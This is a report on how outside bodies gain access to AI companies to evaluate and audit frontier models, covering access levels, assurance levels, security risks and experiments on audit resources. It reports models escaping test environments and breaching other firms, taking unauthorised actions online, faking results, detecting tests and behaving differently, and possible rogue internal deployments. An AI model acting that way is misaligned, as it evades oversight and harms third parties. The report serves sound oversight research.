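# Outside Access to AI Companies: Audit Rights, Confidentiality Agreements and the Capacity of Oversight Bodies

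## Who inspects AI companies, and what they depend on the companies for

AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer questions for the public and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Regulators, researchers and campaigners want to know whether such a model could help someone break into a network or build a weapon, whether its safeguards work, and whether the company keeps its promises. Here, "oversight body" means any outside party that tries to find out, from a government agency with legal powers to a university group with an ordinary user account. The work is difficult for nearly all of them because the company holds the evidence.

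### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can open an account and question a released model, but much of the risk lies in things they can't examine that way. A company may test a model for months before release, and it never releases some models. Its staff also use models inside the company. The company runs its own safety tests, chooses which results to publish, and keeps the logs of what went wrong. Only its own people know how hard it would be to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

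In an August 2026 *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote that the most important findings are also the hardest to verify, because the results of prerelease tests and containment experiments stay largely inside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this but objected that nobody outside them could have discovered the events, reproduced them or confirmed the accounts.

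The OpenAI case, an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, supports his point. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Even a skilled outsider would not have found it by testing OpenAI's public products. In the other case, even Anthropic did not know what had happened until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own records. It then learned that, some months earlier, a contractor's mistake had left a test environment open to the internet and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three other firms.

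*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), which recounts that discovery, argues that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman heads Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification. The claim is a little too strong, since Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, also credits independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators with bringing recent incidents to light. But outsiders have much less to notice when an incident has no outside victim.

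The gap will probably widen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give four reasons:

- Companies may keep dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers.
- They may publish less about risks, because criminals and hostile states could exploit the details.
- As systems grow more complex, a final answer tells a tester less about how the system arrived at it.
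- More capable models may give deceptive answers, or deliberately do badly on a test.

Many of these authors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessment, so they have a stake in the argument. Still, the OpenAI prototype is a clear example of a risk that arose in internal use.

The companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A detailed account of how a model might help with a biological weapon could help somebody make one. Weights and training methods are valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, and logs may contain customers' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside access than exists today, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. They propose that independent experts examine the secret material under strict controls and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

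Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### The oversight bodies

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that an audit only produces information. To hold anyone accountable, somebody has to understand that information and act on it. Oversight bodies differ a good deal in how far they can act.

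A regulator can demand documents, impose fines and sometimes order changes, so it depends less on the company's goodwill than any other inspector does. But it can act only within the law it enforces. California requires AI companies to report certain serious incidents, but according to GovAI, state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

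Government testing institutes have technical staff but usually no power to give companies orders. They include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements provide for tests before and after release, and the companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. An institute can still warn the company and brief the rest of the government. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' tests before release found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

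Private and non-profit evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test models or review a company's practices. Some depend on the companies for money as well as access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report on the Hugging Face attack, explains that METR's policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of the models. An evaluator cannot compel a company to do anything, but it can raise its findings with the company in private, publish as much as its agreement allows, or decline to work with the company again.

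Academics can publish their work, and other scientists can then try to repeat it. Most academics use the leading models through ordinary accounts, which the company can restrict. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that many companies block certain requests, which also blocks some research into safety flaws. Researchers can avoid these restrictions by using models that anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto used such models to demonstrate a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. They did not need any company's permission, but their result does not show what the companies' unreleased models can do.

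Civil society groups (campaigners, think tanks and public-interest researchers) seldom get inside access to AI companies. They use what others have made public to press for action. For example, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) presents a memo that responds to new regulation in New York State and calls for independent incident reporting. The paper cites the Toronto worm and the summer's incidents.

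Journalists have no formal access either, but people talk to them. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) links to a Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, which reported that OpenAI's agent had compromised an account at a second technology firm. It links to another Reuters story that relayed The Information's reporting about Meta. Reporters can also compare a company's account with an outsider's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) did this on the day OpenAI released 37 pages and the outside researchers released 91, and it pointed out to readers what OpenAI had left out.

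### Evaluation, audit, inspection and investigation

People often use these four words interchangeably, though the activities call for different evidence and end in different products.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one in which AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing, put unused test questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that kept the model's weights from AVERI and the questions from Google. Such a test produces a measurement, which does not by itself settle whether the model is safe enough.

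An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Few other reviews qualify. Krywko found no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Cotra (2026), who works for one such reviewer, METR, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is much to audit yet, because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

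In a regulatory inspection, an official uses legal powers to check whether a company is obeying the law. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

An incident investigation starts from an event and works backwards to its causes. For example, Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI read the records of what the company's agents had done during the attack and tried to explain why.

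How thoroughly an outsider can inspect a model depends partly on their access to it. Black-box access lets them only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access also gives them things such as output probabilities, the model's written reasoning or a version without safeguards. White-box access lets them inspect or work on the model's internals, such as its weights or activations (the values it computes as it runs).

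Diakopoulos treats black-box access as the minimum and would have any further access depend on the question being investigated. For instance, having the weights helps an evaluator test whether a little extra training removes a model's safeguards. Apollo Research (2026) makes a more general case for white-box access. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test, so good behaviour seen from outside may be weak evidence of how they behave in real use. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and has an interest in evaluators getting more access, but Transluce's experiments are consistent with its argument. Krywko reports that models in those experiments gave somewhat more cautious answers when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company.

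### Access by consent and access by right

Diakopoulos writes that an outside auditor can take part before a model's release only if the company invites it or the law requires its involvement. When access is by invitation, the company decides who comes in, what they see, for how long and on what conditions, and it can decline to invite them again. An auditor with a right of access can demand it, and the company may not refuse. That right usually comes from a statute. A contract can also create one for as long as it runs, but the company has to agree to the contract first.

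Most outside access to AI companies today depends on the companies' consent, even when a government is involved. CAISI, a government body, tests models under agreements with the companies. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, calls the evaluators' position "limited, precarious and often remote".

Investigators can get a great deal of access when a company consents. OpenAI planned for Wijk and colleagues to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data. It also set the dates that the investigation would cover and could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

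There is weaker evidence that others feel the same pressure. An online commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a critical essay, discusses its example of staff at evaluation organisations who fear losing access to models if they speak out. The account is second-hand and names nobody, though one would expect such fear wherever the party under scrutiny controls access. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, therefore looks for a form of oversight that does not need the industry's permission.

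A legal right of access may not be enough. The statute may cover the wrong events, as California's threshold did in the Hugging Face case, and an agency that can demand a model may lack staff who can test it. Brundage and colleagues think most governments will struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision.

### From voluntary testing to the summer of 2026

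Outside testing of the leading models began as a voluntary arrangement. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release, and the testing commitments that companies made around the British government's AI Safety Summit that November were also voluntary. By the spring of 2024 critics were complaining that outside evaluators got little early access, while Anthropic said that working with METR had taken considerable engineering support. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (March 2024), a US government report, accepted that independent evaluators can do some of their work without a company's help but sometimes need access that only the company can give. That August the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements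 With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access, and participation was still voluntary.

AVERI launched in early 2026 to make outside auditing effective and universal, an aim its co-founder Brundage sets out in *The Launch of AVERI*. Calls for outside checks multiplied after that summer's incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, and that it asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst. Freedman and Hadfield backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that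 would license independent organisations to verify companies' safety frameworks. GovAI called for mandatory independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses. In September, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company's offices.

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force responded that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and that within days it put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

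## Kinds of access to a model and to the company behind it

An AI company that promises an evaluator "access" may mean a week of sending questions to a model, or months with the company's records and staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work. Because they focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, they say little about interviewing staff, visiting premises or reading records of decisions, which an audit of a whole company also requires.

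### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can find out whether it will write working attack code for someone who asks in the right way. Failing to get such code is harder to interpret, because nobody can try every request and a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Access to output probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, then selects one at random according to those probabilities. If it selects a harmful option once in a thousand times, an evaluator who sees only the selections needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that option at least once. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can read off the one-in-a-thousand figure, at least where the model answers without reasoning first.

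Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, help show whether it failed at a task or declined to do it. If a model refuses every dangerous request, evaluators need to test a version without safeguards to find out whether it is capable of helping.

Activations may reveal information that never appears in the model's output. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 paper on tampering with models, gives the example of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. It reports that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, and recommends checking the training data as well. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses, can bring out an ability that safety training has hidden, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines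 how much such access improves an audit.

Documents give evaluators information that testing cannot. A breakdown of the training data shows which dangerous subjects the model could have learned. The system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and the list of tools show what the released product can do. Full internal test reports let an outsider check whether the company published only its favourable results. Evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues note that for one evaluation, OpenAI only confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

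Logs show what people and models did, and interviews show how staff make decisions in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows what such information adds. METR learned how the companies used their models and something about how they had built them. None of the four companies' most capable models could reason through long chains of steps without writing them out, which gave METR a reason to think that monitoring the written reasoning would work. METR also relied on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. On-site access lets evaluators inspect hardware and read documents that a company would never send out.

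Time and computing power limit what evaluators can do with their access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories accept commitments under the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot build new ones or rerun those that failed.

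An evaluation's result can also depend on its computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which the UK institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the text fragments that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. Results can also depend on how much time staff have to check them. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read the runs and discounted successes that the model got by cheating.

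One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. A tester with all the training data but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, and a reviewer with only four days to read a thousand pages of documents would get little use from them.

### Access Levels and the EU's Code

The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators suitable access but does not specify what that means in practice. It distinguishes between "best practice", which is what companies generally accept; "the state of the art", which is the forefront of research and practice; and "more innovative" methods, which go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level (AL) for each.

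| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching standard** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| **Model** | Outputs; reasoning traces; versions from different points in training; versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning; output probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output); fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
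| **Information** | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; how safeguards work and perform | Settings for tools and data access; detailed description of the company's test methods | Contents of datasets; design of the agent software; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
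| **Possible use** | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

AL1 is supposed to be black-box access, yet it includes reasoning traces and model versions without safety training, which go well beyond questions and answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three labels but puts raw reasoning traces in AL2. A company and an evaluator who agree on "AL1" should therefore still write down what it includes.

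The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they accept that others may read it differently. They put items in AL2 largely because some company had already given someone that access, and they put white-box access in AL3 because, as far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. The standard therefore depends on what companies have already offered, and if they offered less, the state of the art would presumably fall too. The Code's text gives some protection against that. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that the Code already includes activations and gradients in what in-house evaluators should have where appropriate.

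### Assurance levels and the whole company

Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit and what the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What auditors inspect | For how long | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | One system, through black-box access to several versions, with reasoning traces; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Usually a few weeks | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
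| **AAL-2: moderate** | One or more systems, with grey-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff across departments | Months | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3: high** | Any system, process or decision; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
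| **AAL-4: very high** | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuously | Deliberate deception, so far as the tools can detect it | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

At AAL-1 an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules for this model. Neither auditor could rule out that the company was lying. AAL-4 is for cases where ruling that out matters most, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

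Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for the most capable models in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. Both could cost several million dollars a year.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a sound finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Auditors may examine the safest product while a riskier model, such as the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, runs internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so customers use a version the auditors never tested. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request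 in a chat carries out the same task in small steps as an agent. A company may also guard its public service well but protect its weights poorly, so a thief could copy them and bypass the safeguards the auditors had approved.

They therefore want auditors to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how it is used, and how the company makes decisions. METR's study of agents at the four companies is perhaps the closest example so far. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broad access allowed it to reach this conclusion without the caveats in its earlier work. This is METR's judgement of its own project, but tests of a released model could hardly have shown whether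 a company would notice a rogue deployment on its own computers.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

The argument by Apollo Research and AVERI concerns one kind of risk, the loss of human control over AI systems. Companies increasingly use models as agents that choose their own way to reach a goal, so evaluators need to know whether a model would deceive the people it works for. A test can show this only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

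Recent models often detect that they are being tested. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark included speculation about being in a test.

Apollo also argues that models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. When researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

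Apollo also argues that reasoning traces are not enough to find these cases, because models do not always write down their suspicions. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned suspecting a test 0.8% of the time, while its activations showed signs of unspoken suspicion 6.5% of the time. Using a newer method that turns activations into written explanations, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned any suspicion. Apollo adds that safety training may teach a model to stop expressing a thought without removing it, and that activations are harder to disguise than text.

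It concludes that evaluators should be able to see reasoning traces and activations, fine-tune the model, and test versions with reduced safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should have whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

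Some of these steps are better supported than others. The o3 experiment is the most direct evidence that suspicion affects behaviour, but it required editing the model's reasoning, not seeing its internals. The case for access to activations depends mainly on Anthropic's figures, which are indirect signs of what a model "suspects". Suspicion also doesn't always change the outcome. OpenAI describes an Apollo test in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to do badly, because a high score might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. In 52% of runs, the traces showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, but it still answered correctly. Apollo asks evaluators to assume that suspicion is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That may be a prudent rule, but it assumes more than the figures show.

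Apollo Research says little about security beyond expecting that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, and it leaves the technical details to researchers. By September it had concluded that the timing of access also mattered. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model come too late to catch dangers that arise during development.

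### The security objection

A company cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them, the way it can cancel a password. Anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely, without filters or the risk of being banned. If the model can help build a weapon, a leak harms the public as well as the company. An audit that leaks weights can give a dangerous model to someone who intends to misuse it, while one that misses something leaves a danger undiscovered.

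Much shallower access can also reveal sensitive information. Outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. A competitor can train an imitation on enough of the model's ordinary answers, as OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, and under some conditions even its weights. Test results are sensitive too, because others could use a list of the prompts that defeated a safeguard to defeat it themselves.

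Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers, who can try them instead of a well-protected AI company. Several evaluators hold information from competing companies, so a break-in at one could expose all of its clients. An employee may also unintentionally carry know-how from one client to the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, therefore says in its report on third-party assessments that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and only after proving they can protect it.

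The tests themselves can also be dangerous. The Anthropic models that got into three firms' systems were running without their cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could see what they could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5, again without those safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

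The RUSI report tries to sort these dangers. Google supported the project, though the views are the authors' own. After three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, Hurel and colleagues drew up an Access–Risk Matrix. The rows are types of access, from asking questions to using the company's computing infrastructure. The columns are seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of how the company built it;
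- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Another column covers use of the model to cause real harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of attack and that the attack would be much harder without it.

The right to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest, with high ratings for manipulation, safeguard bypass, harmful use and lingering access. Read-only access to the internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Access to training data is rated high for reconstruction and exposure, and access to evaluation results is rated high for exposure. Even just questioning the model gets one high rating, for safeguard bypass.

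Those ratings are expert judgements about what each kind of access makes possible, not estimates of how often it happens. Plain questioning rates high for safeguard bypass because nobody can trick a model without talking to it. But millions of customers can already talk to a released model, so one more evaluator adds very little risk. Most of the report's real cases do not involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

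METR (2026) has since described two cases from an evaluator's own systems. METR sorts the company data it holds into four classes, two of them sensitive. The lower sensitive class covers unreleased models, hidden reasoning and models without safeguards, and the higher one covers secrets such as architecture, training methods and internal incidents.

In March 2026 a METR researcher put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. A flaw silently switched off the login check, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the application. An attacker asked the AI agent running there for its access key to a company's models, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. The company had given METR the credits free, so there was no spending limit, and METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages. The key gave access only to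 public models, because the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. At the time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of test results. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive models. The hackers tried the route in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it.

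METR now keeps its public applications separate from its internal systems, has hired a head of security and has added spending alerts. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. Neither incident involved white-box access or an especially sophisticated attack. This supports the companies' worry about evaluators' everyday security, but also suggests that refusing deep access would not have prevented the incidents. Keeping sensitive work separate limited the damage in March, but a filing mistake in May partly undid that separation.

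### Secure ways of giving access

Evaluators can often use a model's internals without holding a copy of the model. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers an interface through which evaluators can request activations or run fine-tuning jobs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals to match the depth of access to the risk, from ordinary queries to secure enclaves in which an outsider can verify a model's parameters. For access to documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest company-issued devices, on-site reading rooms, and splitting the work so that only a few auditors see the most sensitive items. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for giving evaluators employee-like access under the company's own security controls.

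Hurel and colleagues pair each risk with technical, procedural and contractual measures. They list enclaves, logs of each session and a duty to destroy data afterwards as protections against theft. For stolen credentials, they recommend hardware keys and a check of the evaluator's security before work begins. They also say accounts should expire automatically. The company is responsible for all the technical measures, while most of the others are a joint responsibility.

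Reviewing an evaluator's sessions and queries to catch theft can interfere with an independent test, because the company also sees the test questions and can prepare the model for them next time. Brundage and colleagues want environments that keep the company from watching or influencing the tests. Enclaves could protect both sides, as they did in AVERI's test of a small Gemini model. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried enclaves, though as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

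Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach, and that tools already used in other industries can manage the remaining risks. This seems right for output probabilities and supervised fine-tuning, since companies have offered both before. The comparison with other industries is weaker for white-box access, because a leaked model might help someone attack a power grid, while the secrets that financial auditors handle would not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that secure infrastructure can make deeper scrutiny possible. It also reports a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what companies have put in place.

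### An access package for one question

Suppose a company claims that the customer version of its new model won't significantly help a moderately skilled criminal break into a firm's network. An auditor wants to check only that claim.

The auditor needs the model exactly as the company will release it, and the same model without safety filters or safety training. If the version without safeguards would not help a criminal, the company's claim that the model is safe holds however well the filters work. Otherwise the claim depends on the filters, and the auditor should also see their response to each request, a description of how they work, their known weaknesses and the company's full test results. Reasoning traces would help the auditor tell whether the model was unable to do a task or refused to do it. Twenty business days is a reasonable minimum for testing, with enough computing power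 to continue until performance levels off. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the auditor should report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

The auditor could interview the staff who run the filters to find out who can change them and how often they do. After release, the auditor should check that customers have the version it tested.

This is roughly AL1 with some additions from AL2 and AL3, but without the weights or most details of the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to similar terms, giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known vulnerabilities. The auditor would have grounds to ask for activations if the model without safeguards did surprisingly badly and its reasoning showed signs of treating the task as a possible test. The auditor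 should be able to fine-tune the model if customers can.

The unguarded version of the model is the most dangerous item in the package. Someone who stole the auditor's login could use it for real attacks, so the company should host it, require a hardware key and end the access on a fixed date. The model might also attack a real system during a test, as Anthropic's did, so someone has to confirm before the first run that the test environment is cut off from the internet. Any method that gets past the filters should stay on the company's servers until the company has fixed the weakness. The auditor needs the company's written promise not to study the auditor's test questions.

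Even a favourable result would apply only to people who use the model through the company's service. It would not show how hard the weights are to steal, and a criminal who had them would be using the model without the service's safeguards.

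## How much access an audit needs: the experimental evidence

In January 2024, most outsiders who tested the leading closed models had little more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. But in 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, Google had written that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing.

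### The argument against black-box audits

Black-box testers cannot try every possible input, and Casper and colleagues add that the testers' choice of questions biases the result. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

A black-box auditor can't examine a system's components separately. If the system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the output can look the same. An auditor with access to the model's internals can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and can then automate the search for failures instead of relying on guesswork. Casper and colleagues add that training data and records of the company's methods help auditors trace a problem back to the decision that caused it.

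The paper, three of whose authors worked at Apollo Research, reviews what each auditing technique requires and concludes that access to a model's internals and to documents allows substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. It does not test this by giving auditors with different access the same task and measuring how much their results differ.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They wrote that black-box results are sure to reflect how a system behaves in practice. This claim is harder to defend now, because some models recognise tests and, as Gasser et al. (2026) note in *AI's Measurement Trap*, can also detect what a test is for. Cen and Alur left open which audits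 need more than black-box access.

### A simulated auditor

Cen returned to that question in November 2026 with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho. In the experiments of Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The probe receives some information from the model under audit and returns a verdict, such as "honest" or "lie". The researchers know the right answers, so they can score it. They vary three resources:

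- model access, which starts with the output alone, then adds the model's scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time from the output inwards;
- data, meaning the number of queries to the model, or of transcripts of its replies, that the auditor can use;
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output, so an auditor who can read them has white-box access.

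For each combination of resources, the researchers trained the probe 64 times with different random choices. They then drew level curves, which join the combinations that perform equally well. If a curve runs from much data and little access to little data and much access, an auditor can substitute one for the other, at a rate given by the curve's slope. If a curve runs parallel to the data axis, more data does not improve the audit.

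In these experiments, more computing power only makes the auditor's own tool larger, whereas in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, a bigger budget let the model under test work for longer. A finding that extra computing power helps little here is therefore no reason to cut the budget for testing agents.

### Fairness gaps and faked answers

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women it would approve for a loan. Goyal and his colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) with gaps of many sizes. The probe estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

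For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's scores and hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

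In the second task, the company cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe has to detect the switch. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

With only the yes-or-no output, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even with 1,400 queries per model and the largest probe, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps information about the question that later layers lose. These averages include auditors with a single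 query per model, who did little better than chance at any level of access. More data brought little improvement beyond about 100 queries.

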